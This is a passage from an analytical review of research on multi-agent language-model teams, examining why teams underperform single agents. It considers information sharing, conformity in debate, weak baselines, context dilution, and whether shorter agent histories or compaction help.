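Teams of two perform 15% to 49% worse than the single agent, and teams of fifty perform 80% to 100% worse on the two harder levels. But the single agent also does much worse further down the table, because the dataset grows with the team. An agent's share of the data averaged 312 tokens, so a single agent doing the work of a hundred had to process roughly 31,000 tokens. Either the longer input or the longer calculation could explain why its success rate on first-level tasks fell from 96.7% to 20.0%. The 100% loss in the last row is a drop of only ten percentage points.

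The team figures in this table also don't match the rest of the study. They average 62% for teams of two, but GPT-OSS-120B teams of that size succeed only 34.4% of the time in the main results. With that lower figure, the average performance loss for two agents would be about 61% instead of 31%. The direction of the result is clear, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

### Failing to share and failing to combine

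A team can fail to share a fact with the agent that needs it, or that agent can receive all the facts and fail to combine them into the right answer. Chu and Shen draw a similar distinction between selection and utilization. Dilution in the ordinary sense can explain only the second kind of failure, because a fact must be in an agent's context before it can lose influence there.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their agents mostly fail to combine information. Their main evidence is a partial-correctness score, which gives credit for answers that are nearly right. On first-level tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial-correctness score of 88.0% but a success rate of 62.0%. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the agents had nearly all the information but failed to turn it into a correct answer.

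The score can't really show whether an agent collected all the information, because on these tasks it counts an answer as correct if it is within a tolerance of the true one. An agent that averages the data of 95 out of 99 teammates will usually come close enough, even though it is missing data from four of them. On third-level tasks with 50 or more agents, success fell to zero while partial scores stayed between 8% and 16%. The partial score at that level is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence as a share of the total length. A shuffled list of 500 numbers would score about 8%, because it already contains an ordered subsequence of about 40. DeepSeek's published partial scores also average 59% across the three levels but 47% across the three protocols, although both averages should cover the same runs.

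The message logs are better evidence. Liu and colleagues analyzed 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 112 runs (37.2%), an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough teammates. In 86 (28.6%), an agent received all the data but calculated wrongly, for example submitting 619 instead of 620. In 90 (29.9%), agents submitted different answers. Many runs had more than one of these problems. If every run with an early submission failed, those runs made up about three quarters of the failures. In that case, agents failed to share information at least as often as they failed to combine it, although Liu and colleagues also count the decision to stop asking as a reasoning error.

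In one team of 100 agents, an agent submitted its checksum after receiving data from only 28 agents, so removing messages could not have helped it.

### Fewer messages per pair

Agents in larger teams also sent fewer messages to each teammate. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the average number of messages from one agent to another fell from 2.80 in teams of two to 0.72 in teams of twenty and 0.14 in teams of a hundred. Multiplying by the number of teammates gives about 14 messages sent per agent in teams of twenty and in teams of a hundred. In a team of a hundred, an agent that sends 14 direct messages can reach at most 14 of its 99 teammates.

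That is plenty for finding a maximum if every agent knows which one is collecting the numbers, since the best method needs only 0.02 messages per pair in a team of a hundred. It is too few if agents try to contact everyone individually, as they often did when sorting. The decline in messages per pair therefore doesn't prove by itself that large teams communicate too little, but together with the early submissions it suggests that many did. Redundant messages alone can't explain those failures.

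The average DeepSeek agent used 7.5% of its context window, or under 10,000 tokens, but the fullest context reached 77%. Liu and colleagues attribute the most crowded contexts to redundant broadcasts, long discussions that never converged, and agents that copied whole message histories.

Adding a planning round before agents exchanged data raised DeepSeek's success rate with direct messages from 39.9% to 47.2% on the second level and from 11.5% to 17.8% on the third. Successful runs took fewer rounds than failed ones (8.3 versus 12.7) but had more messages per agent (31.2 versus 27.4).

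### Do undirected messages distract?

If unneeded messages distract agents, broadcasting should do the most harm on first-level tasks, where most agents need only the final result, and less on third-level tasks, where every agent needs nearly all the information.

| Model | Level | Broadcast | Direct messages | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 69.7% | 62.9% | 53.5% |
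| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Third | 14.7% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 19.6% | 34.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Third | 9.7% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | First | 9.0% | 27.6% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Third | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The two weaker models fit this prediction, but DeepSeek did better with broadcasts at both levels. The weaker models' results also have other possible explanations. GPT-OSS wrote almost four times as many tokens with direct messages as with broadcasts, so it may have benefited from the extra work. Qwen sent only about a fifth as many messages per pair when it had to broadcast, so its agents may have had too little information rather than too much.

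*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It builds decision tasks from contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and software, and identifies for each a minimal set of facts that together determine the answer. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were spread over a team than when one model received them all. The success rate fell another 19.9 points when agents had to find their facts in source documents.

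In one experiment on 44 tax problems, one agent held all but one of the key facts, and some teammates held none. All agents wrote their messages at the same time, and a separate model read them and decided. The researchers then had the model decide again using the same messages, except those from agents without a key fact. Removing those messages raised success from 21.2% to 68.9% when the agents who wrote them had received source documents, but made almost no difference when they had received no documents (69.9% versus 68.9%).

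Both versions included the key facts the other agents had sent, so this is strong evidence that teammates' messages can make an agent use a fact less effectively. The test also shows that an uninformed agent does little harm until it has something plausible to write about. Park and colleagues note that the test can't separate the effect of a longer transcript from the effect of distracting or contradictory statements.

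Very short messages also reduce success. On two sets of legal tasks, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens and 78.6% when the limit was 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

### Why agents keep facts to themselves

Agents often don't know that they have information others lack. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts the hidden profile, a test from social psychology. All agents share some facts, which favor a wrong choice, and each also has facts of its own. Nobody tells them that their information differs.

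In one example, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four agents know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a bridge leads there. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but both together do. Another pair of facts rules out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill.

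Li and colleagues found that, across 65 tasks and 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Agents could generally combine facts once someone had stated them, but they tended to reach agreement based on what everyone already knew. The problem got worse in larger groups. The generated tasks, which make up most of the benchmark, may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only some of them. Human groups had a similar problem on three of the tasks, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% with full information.

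The laptop team could fail in this way if the finance agent assumed that everyone knew the $24,000 limit. A coordinator can also keep a fact from being shared by asking too narrow a question. In Park and colleagues' financial tasks, coordinated teams did especially badly when one agent held nearly all the key facts. Almost every agent that was needed spoke, but the coordinator asked that agent about one item and it reported only that item. The extra disadvantage of having the facts concentrated in one agent disappeared when the researchers replaced the coordinator's questions with "It is your turn to contribute."

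Agents can also share their conclusions and leave out the facts behind them. In an experiment by Chu and Shen, one agent knew the specifications an order required and another knew the product's specifications. When they exchanged only their estimates of the probability of a match, the team was right in 44 of 60 cases. When they forwarded the specifications, it was right in all 60. If there are two equally likely connector types, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, and pooling the estimates doesn't show whether the connectors match.

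Agents can often send less if the one that needs information asks for it first. Suppose one agent holds a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and another needs one of them. Sending the whole table takes 64 bits, while naming the entry takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. With messages limited to 64 tokens, Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent asked first, but only 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit without knowing which entry was needed. For tables of this size, asking first had no advantage when a compact encoding let the whole table fit.

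### The collaboration tax for two agents

Even pairs have difficulty putting their information together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two copies of a model different halves of a puzzle and let them talk for up to 50 exchanges. The tax is

s_solo − s_pair

where s_solo is the average score of one agent with the whole puzzle and s_pair is the pair's average score. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit. In a further control, one agent received both halves in the same form as the pair did and had to merge them alone. These are the averages for eleven models:

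| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent could combine the halves with little loss, so most of the drop in performance came from collaboration. This limits what Silo-Bench can show about reasoning in general, because agents that reason badly in a team may do well with the same material alone.

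Splitting the information between two agents generally hurt stronger models less, and in two cases it helped. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on the constraint puzzles than the same model working alone. An ideal single agent can't do worse than a pair, since it has all the information and could work out both sides of the conversation itself. Actual models are not ideal, and a partner may prompt them to check something they would otherwise miss.

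Sun and colleagues found four common faults in failed conversations. Agents made claims that neither half of the puzzle supported, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, didn't write down their combined information, and accepted an answer without working through it again. Two thirds of failed conversations had at least two of these faults, so failing to share information and failing to combine it often occur together.

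Instructions to counter all four faults recovered an estimated 38% of the tax. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the reported gain in average score is 0.079 in one analysis and 0.037 in another. The conversations had fewer turns, but their total length grew by 43%, from about 7,900 to 11,200 characters. Results improved even though agents had to cite sources, restate facts from both halves and repeat calculations.

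### A hundred agents and more

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested networks in which agents can write only to their neighbors. The tasks were classic coordination problems, such as choosing one leader or forming pairs without conflicts. On networks of 4 to 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of the problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70%. The study tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash on larger networks, and its success rate fell to nearly zero at 100 agents.

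Part of this decline comes from the scoring, because a run counts as a success only if the whole network's answer is valid. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of being right, all the agents in a 16-agent network would be right 61% of the time, compared with only 5% for a 100-agent network. Transcripts of smaller networks also show that some agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed a strategy without telling their neighbors. Agents usually accepted what their neighbors told them, including mistakes.

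An older system, MacNet, seems to show the opposite. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reports effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents. The largest network had 64 agents that produced work and one critic on each link between two of them, for a total of 64 + 2,016 = 2,080 agents when every possible link was present. Quality rose with size and then leveled off, and 16 producing agents seemed a reasonable choice.

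MacNet avoided very long contexts by passing on only the finished piece of work, not the discussion that led to it. In a fully linked network, the final agent's context therefore grows in proportion to the number of producing agents, whereas passing on every discussion would make it grow with the square of that number. A drawback was that deep networks sometimes lost track of distant agents' work and reverted to an earlier version. MacNet also provides little evidence about divided information, because its agents improved a shared piece of work and did not each start with a private fact.

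### Large teams that completed real projects

In 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming software, reported that hundreds of agents could work on one codebase for weeks and make real progress. In its first design, all agents had equal roles and coordinated through a shared file. Cursor wrote in a follow-up that this design "failed quickly". Agents had to lock the file before changing it, and they held the locks too long or forgot to release them. According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the company's account of the project, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A version without locks worked more reliably, but agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

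Cursor then separated the roles. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete, according to a blog post by Willison (2026). A worker in such a system needs its task and the relevant code, not the conversations of hundreds of other agents. Cursor still had to restart agents periodically because they drifted or became too narrowly focused. This example does not establish whether shorter histories help in general.

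A smaller team at Anthropic used less hierarchy. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, for $20,000. *How Claude Built a C Compiler (with Agent Teams)*, an independent explainer, adds that agents claimed tasks by creating lock files and then merged their changes into a shared repository.

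Neither company reports a controlled comparison with a single agent or a smaller team, so these projects show that large teams can work, but not that their size was ideal. These teams also had an advantage over the teams in Silo-Bench. Their code was in a shared repository, so an agent that missed a message could often look up what it needed, and it could run the program to check whether its changes worked.

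## Are dilution and redundancy the cause, or something else?

In short debates, conformity usually explains lost accuracy better than a long context does. Discussion can also add little in many debates because every agent starts with the same information. Separately, researchers have often compared teams with weak baselines, which made discussion look more useful than it was. Dilution is still a plausible cause in some cases, but no experiment has cleanly separated it from the other causes.

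### Weak baselines

A team that makes fifteen calls to a model often beats a single call even if the agents' messages don't help, because repeated attempts alone improve accuracy. A fairer baseline is a vote over several separate answers, or one agent with the same budget as the team.

*PACE* audits nine published studies, covering 516 team configurations, and sorts the results by type of baseline. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used several samples or a matched budget. In 123 cases, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a sampled baseline. In 53 of those cases, the team had no advantage over the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 teams' gains over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance.

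The deficit was 5.1 points against sampled answers but 1.2 points against baselines with a matched resource. The audit also isn't a random sample of the literature. Six of its nine studies were themselves skeptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. Adding two moderately positive studies of typical size would make the overall deficit statistically insignificant.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), one of the nine studies, clearly shows how much the baseline matters. It tested two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Five agents answered separately and then debated, reading only the answers from the previous round. The vote used the agents' answers from before the debate.

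| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Vote over five answers | 74.7% |
| Two rounds of debate | 71.5% |
| Three rounds | 69.5% |
| Five rounds | 69.1% |

Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer, but it made the team's result worse than it was before any agent read a message.

The loss was uneven, though. With Qwen2.5-7B, two rounds of debate lowered accuracy on simple arithmetic from 99% to 76%, but on the other six tests debate and voting averaged almost the same (73.4% and 73.2%). With Llama 3.1 8B, debate did worse on five of the seven tests.

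Weak baselines can explain why debate looked helpful in some studies and not in others, but not why a team ends up less accurate than its own first answers.

### Equal thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The paper tests five team designs and four models on questions that require linking several facts. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and another model call combines the results. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

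| Limit on thinking tokens | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Sequential team | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because models produced hardly any useful reasoning at that limit. From 1,000 tokens on, debate gradually caught up with the single agent, which is consistent with debaters having been short of tokens. The sequential team stayed about four points behind even at 10,000 tokens, so its deficit probably had another cause.

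In 124 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the sequential team was wrong. The transcripts show that in 23 of those cases, the team had written the correct answer somewhere in its reasoning but didn't submit it. More often, the team explored many names and drifted away from the question, which is one possible cause of its errors.

Systems could use less than the limit. In the same transcripts, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent, which makes the single agent's result more impressive. The limit also excluded prompts, so the messages that agents read from each other didn't count toward it.

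Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from it. Because M depends on Y only through C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can't reveal more about the answer than the context they came from. But this favors a single agent only if that agent uses its context well, so they also tested what happens when the context is damaged.

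The test used Qwen3-30B with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. When 30% of the context's tokens were replaced with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 70%, the sequential team did better, so a team may cope better with a badly corrupted context. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics instead, which is closer to context dilution, made both systems worse, but the single agent kept its lead.

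### Agents with nothing to tell each other

If all three agents in the laptop team received the same complete brief, they would be in the situation that *PACE* calls contextual redundancy. A proposition expresses the consequence formally. Let X₀ be the material that every agent has, X₁ to X_K the private material of K agents, and H the full transcript of their discussion. If

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X₀) = 0

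then

I(Y; H | X₀) = 0

If the agents' private material adds no information about the answer beyond what everyone already has, neither does the transcript, because the agents produce it from their material and some randomness unrelated to the answer.

Discussion may still help, because the proposition describes an ideal reader who draws every possible conclusion from X₀, and real models don't. The question "What is 4,817 × 3,926?" fully determines its answer, but a model may still get it wrong and do better with more computation. Debate, separate answers and longer reasoning are all ways to use that extra computation, and the proposition doesn't show which is most efficient. It also excludes outside feedback. If an agent runs a program to test an answer, the result is new evidence.

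*PACE* compared debate with voting over separate answers in a controlled experiment. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The uncertainty is about five points either way, so the two methods may be equally good. Voting after the first round would have saved 78% of the debate's tokens and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

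The information that agents hold privately has to be judged as a whole. Suppose three agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the answer is whether the sum is odd or even. Knowing any two bits doesn't help predict the answer, which depends on all three. Someone who evaluated each message as it arrived would find the first two worthless, although the team needs both.

Shared information therefore explains why many debates gain little over voting. But an ideal team whose members had nothing new to tell each other would at least keep its accuracy, so any loss of accuracy must have another cause.

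### How conformity lowers accuracy

Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion. In that round, each wrong agent has a probability a of being corrected, and each right agent has a probability b of being misled. The share that is right afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The change is therefore

p′ − p = a − (a + b)p

which is zero when

p* = a/(a + b)

Accuracy falls if the team starts above the threshold p* and rises if it starts below. If agents correct 15% of wrong answers each round (a = 0.15) and abandon 10% of right ones (b = 0.10), the threshold is 0.60. A team that starts at 75% loses 7.5 points and gains 3.75, so it falls to 71.25% after one round. It falls to about 68.4% after the second and then approaches 60%. With the same agents, a team that starts at 45% rises to 48.75% after one round.

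This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the context. The agents are better at correcting errors than at spreading them, but a strong team starts with many more right answers than wrong ones, so it can still lose more right answers than it gains.

A reliable check on proposed changes can reverse the decline. If a test blocks nine out of ten changes from right to wrong and allows every correction, b falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to about 94%. The team that starts at 75% then improves to 78%. This may be one reason agents that can run their code benefit more from working together than agents that only exchange opinions.

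The formula assumes that a and b stay the same no matter how many teammates agree. Choi and colleagues instead model each agent as keeping a count for every possible answer. The agent adds one to an answer's count each time a teammate gives that answer, and it chooses its next answer with probability proportional to the counts. An agent with three counts for the right answer and one for a wrong one has a 75% chance of being right. Suppose it then reads answers from four teammates who are also right 75% of the time. On average, it adds three counts to the right answer and one to the wrong one, so its chance of being right stays at 75%.

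In this model, debate doesn't change individual agents' accuracy on average, but it can make the majority vote less accurate. On a question with two options, five independent agents that are each right 75% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If they copy one another until they all agree, the vote is right only 75% of the time. The experiment in *PACE* shows this loss of independence. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

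Following the majority isn't always harmful, though. Choi and colleagues also ran debates in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, compared with 77% for the vote alone. The gain probably came from protecting the good answers from the first vote.

### Conformity and extra text in real debates

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often debaters changed their answers. The table shows their results, with p* calculated from a and b. The last column is the rate at which agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round.

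| Model and test | Wrong agents corrected (a) | Right agents misled (b) | p* | Adopted the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42% | 58.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science and logic | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42% | 70.2% |
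| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54% | 80.5% |

These thresholds don't prove that teammates caused agents to change their answers, because models also change their answers when they simply try again. If every agent ignored its teammates and drew a new answer with a 75% chance of being right, a would be 0.75, b would be 0.25, and p* would be 75%. A test of teammates' influence has to subtract the changes that agents make alone.

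Varying the number of teammates better tests whether length or conformity is the problem. When Qwen agents read answers from two teammates instead of nine, the text they read from teammates shrank by more than three quarters. The rate at which they adopted the common answer fell only from 73.4% to 69.4% on arithmetic, and from 85.5% to 77.2% on science and logic. Their accuracy never exceeded that of agents that revised alone. If length were the main problem, such a large cut should have helped more.

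Ministral's arithmetic result doesn't fit the conformity account. Its agents abandoned 70% of their right answers, but they rarely adopted the common answer and agreed with each other less than agents that worked alone. Reasoning about unrelated problems also lowered their accuracy by 17 points, compared with 28 in debate, even though it contained no answer to the problem they were solving. This is the best evidence for dilution from these debates.

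However, the real cause may be a limit on the length of replies. On arithmetic, agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn. If the published totals cover only the last round, as they appear to, Ministral's replies in debate averaged about 338 tokens. The final answer came after the reasoning, so the limit may have cut off many replies before they reached it. On the science and logic questions, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral abandoned only 14.8% of its right answers. If the limit did cut replies off, the problem was too few tokens rather than a fact buried in a long context.

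### Real messages compared with mismatched ones

*PACE* also describes a test in which agents had useful information to share. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates using ten criteria. All agents saw the same four criteria, which favored the wrong candidate. The other six were split so that each agent saw two, and all ten together favored the right candidate. In a placebo version, agents received messages about other problems instead of their teammates' messages.

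| Condition | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Debate, with all the evidence from round two on | 81.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate with mismatched messages | 24.8% |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% |
| Vote by five agents with split evidence | 7.7% |

Debates with real messages did 6.5 points worse than placebo debates with mismatched ones. The difference could be due to chance (95% interval −14.9 to +1.3), but there is no sign that the content of the real messages helped. The placebo debates also used 48% more tokens, so more text evidently didn't make the result worse.

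The agents' changes of mind suggest why. When an agent and its four teammates all favored the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that choice in 4.4% of cases after reading its teammates' real messages and in 63% after reading mismatched ones. The mismatched messages mainly stopped the agents from confirming each other's mistake. They didn't help agents find the right candidate, since accuracy was close to chance. The mismatched messages also weren't a completely neutral placebo, because the same four candidate names appeared in every problem.

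Missing information also contributed. Agents mentioned 63% of their private criteria in the first round, but there were only 12 problems out of 200 in which every agent mentioned all of its own. Even in those 12, debate was right only a third of the time. Agents that began with partial evidence and then received all of it still scored 11 points lower than a single agent that had everything from the start (second row of the table), perhaps because the early wrong answers were still in their context.

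### Opinions converge even without a right answer

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) studied agreement on contested questions that have no correct answer. They gave 25 agents different roles and starting opinions and let them discuss a topic for ten rounds. From round two on, each agent read its own previous text and those of its neighbors in one of three networks. A separate model rated every text from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

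For each group, Fadel and colleagues also ran the same agents alone, starting from the same first texts. They measured diversity as the variance of the ratings, which is 0 if all agents agree and 1 if they split evenly between the two extremes.

In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variance in opinion than the same agents alone. Opinions became more extreme instead of moving toward a compromise, and in 53 runs every agent that still held a position ended on the same side.

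But agents that worked alone also lost 44% of their variance on average, so part of the convergence came from models rewriting their own text rather than from conversation. Similarly, some facts disappeared in DelibTrace's control even though the agents did not interact.

Fadel and colleagues tried three changes to the agents' prompts and procedures. One had agents keep a private opinion separate from their public one, another removed names and near-duplicate arguments, and the third made agents reason from their own role. Depending on the method, 65 to 84 of 108 runs preserved more variance than the standard discussion, but the changes mostly just delayed the collapse by about one round. Removing duplicates is evidently not enough to keep agents independent.

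The study shows that discussion reduces diversity, but not that it reduces accuracy, and it tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *The Interaction Tax*, which used 11 optimization tasks and matched budgets, found that once different models had read each other's complete work, their proposals converged within one round, before much history can have built up.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

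An experiment would have to vary context length, the novelty of messages and agreement among teammates independently. One way is to write the messages in advance and show them to a single agent just before it answers. The supplier agent in the laptop team, for example, would always have the $24,000 limit in its context and the same number of tokens for reasoning. Researchers could then make three changes, separately and in every combination:

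- add 0, 5,000 or 50,000 tokens of neutral text
- have teammates provide new, useful facts or only repeat what the agent already knows
- have none, half or all of the teammates endorse the plan that costs $26,100

Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Main cause | More neutral text | Repeated facts instead of new ones | More support for the wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution by length | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
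| Nothing new to share | Little change | Discussion stops helping | Little change |
| Conformity | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The causes may also reinforce each other. If wrong plans are more persuasive when the limit is far back in the context, accuracy will fall most when the context is long and teammates agree on the wrong plan. An experiment that varies only context length or only teammates' agreement would miss this interaction.

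Another difficulty is that a teammate's wrong figure can mislead an agent either because the agent trusts the teammate or because the figure competes with the correct one for attention, as the rival codes did in Liu's experiment. To tell these apart, researchers could present the same sentence once as a teammate's recommendation and once as part of a rejected draft. The text would be nearly identical, but only the recommendation would give the agent a reason to conform.

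The experiment would also need a condition in which the agent answers again without any messages, to measure how often its answer changes anyway. It would need many problems, too. The *PACE* debate test used 250 questions and had an uncertainty of about five points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about 1,000 questions.

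## Does giving each agent a shorter history help?

A shorter history usually saves tokens, and it usually helps when the text removed is about other agents' work. It does harm when it leaves out a constraint or an agreement that the agent still needs. Shortening the history changes what an agent reads each time it acts, whereas pruning changes which agents receive each other's messages.

### One agent's history at a time

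The most direct test is Patel's experiment on context pollution, in which an orchestrator answers questions from several agents working at the same time. While it waits, its context holds only a short status summary of each agent. When an agent asks a question, the software replaces that agent's summary with its full history (its task, its earlier questions and answers, and its current output). In the comparison condition, the software loads every agent's full history at once.

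In the first experiments, scripts simulated the agents and MiniMax-M2.7 was the orchestrator. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one expected term. "Mixed up" in the table is the share of answers that contained terms from another agent's task.

| Agents | Decisions per agent | Correct, one history | Correct, all histories | Mixed up, one history | Mixed up, all histories | Tokens read, one / all |
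|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 3 | 96.7% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 56.7% | 561 / 1,191 |
| 5 | About 3 | 96.7% | 38.7% | 14.0% | 52.0% | 633 / 1,720 |
| 10 | About 3 | 90.0% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 29.3% | 816 / 2,883 |
| 5 | 8 | 94.0% | 34.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 1,654 / 5,364 |
| 3 | 15 | 98.4% | 44.2% | 0.9% | 51.6% | 2,755 / 6,573 |

Length can't explain these differences. With three agents and 15 decisions each, the orchestrator read 2,755 tokens of one agent's history, and 98.4% of its answers were correct. With ten agents, it read all their histories, which totaled 2,883 tokens, and 21.0% of its answers were correct. The tasks differed, but the gap is so large that the content of the text must have mattered much more than its length.

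Confusion between agents doesn't explain all the wrong answers either. With ten agents and all histories, 79% of the answers were wrong, but only 29% contained another agent's terms, so about half of all answers contained neither the expected terms nor another agent's. These answers may have been too general, or the orchestrator may have failed in some other way.

The benefit was smaller with real agents. Patel replaced the scripts with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 that wrote their own questions, and replaced keyword scoring with two language models as judges. By one judge's scores, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 79.8% with three agents and from 63.3% to 83.7% with five. The other judge's scores showed nearly the same gains. Contexts in all the experiments averaged no more than 7,000 tokens, so the results show little about the very long histories of working systems.

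The tasks also favored the shorter history because they were mostly unrelated. In one scenario, five agents formed a pipeline where later agents depended on earlier ones, and a single history still did better (94.0% versus 56.7%). But the scoring looked for terms specific to the agent that asked, so an answer would gain little by drawing on another agent's history. In the laptop team, the supplier agent might ask whether to add a warranty. The orchestrator would then have the supplier agent's full history and a status line of about 25 tokens on the finance agent. If that line was "reviewing budget, two of three steps done", the orchestrator would not have the $24,000 limit it needed to answer.

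### Separate workers and short reports

Many systems get a similar effect by giving each worker its own context. The worker receives an assignment, does the searching and trial and error, and returns only a short report.

*RobotUse* (2026) measures what separate contexts save on 40 robot tasks, each attempted three times. It compares subagents working in separate contexts with a single agent doing all the same work in one conversation, with the same model, tools and instructions.

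| | Subagents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 120 attempts | 54 | 49 |
| Model calls per attempt | 41.6 | 41.1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 596,800 | 2,909,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.51 | $1.22 |

The number of calls was almost the same, so token use fell because the calls were shorter, averaging about 14,000 tokens instead of 71,000. Cost fell less than token use, presumably because much of the single agent's input was cached. The difference of five successes could easily be due to chance. If the extra 57,000 tokens per call harmed the single agent's performance, the effect was too small for this test to detect.

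*AOrchestra* (2026) compares three ways of giving workers context on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Workers that received only their instruction lacked important details from earlier steps, while workers that received the whole history got a lot of irrelevant material. Workers did best when the orchestrator selected the relevant parts of the history for them. This requires the orchestrator to identify what is relevant, and the laptop team's orchestrator fails to do so if it leaves the limit out of the supplier agent's assignment.

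Short reports don't remove redundancy between subagents. *Context Cartography* (2026) describes a system in which subagents condense their results before returning them, but nothing merges the reports or removes duplicates. If two subagents look up the same price, the orchestrator receives it twice.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) expresses the trade-off mathematically. Suppose an agent can start a stage of work either from the full history or from a summary. Let G_H and G_M be the negative logarithms of its chance of success in the two cases, so that a lower value is better. Then

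G_M − G_H = h − A

where A is the harm from reading the longer history (the attention tax) and h is the harm from whatever the summary lacks (the handoff tax). The summary is the better start only if A is larger than h.

For example, suppose a long history multiplies the chance of success by 0.90 and the gaps in a summary multiply it by 0.95. Then A is about 0.105 and h is about 0.051, so the summary helps. If a newer model loses only 2% from the long history, A falls to about 0.020, which is less than h, so a summary that helped a weaker model can hurt a stronger one.

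A shorter history can also hurt on harder tasks, although the evidence is slight. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), one copy of a small model drafted each action, and a second copy, which could not see the history, corrected it. This raised overall success from 3.0% to 4.8%, and adding summaries of earlier work raised it to 5.9%. On the hardest tasks, success fell from 1.6% to zero, probably a difference of one task.

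### Compaction in working systems

Compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), it has become the dominant method for long-running agents, and systems typically apply it well before the context window is full.

Tirmazi and colleagues describe how four popular coding agents shorten their histories. Once the conversation passes a set number of tokens, OpenAI's Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed request for a summary, then continues from that summary. Google's Gemini CLI does the same at a configurable percentage of the context window and requests a summary in a fixed structure. Anthropic's Claude Code first tries steps that take less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, and OpenCode can delete the outputs of old tool calls as a separate step. Codex also shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can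 cause the model to be less accurate".

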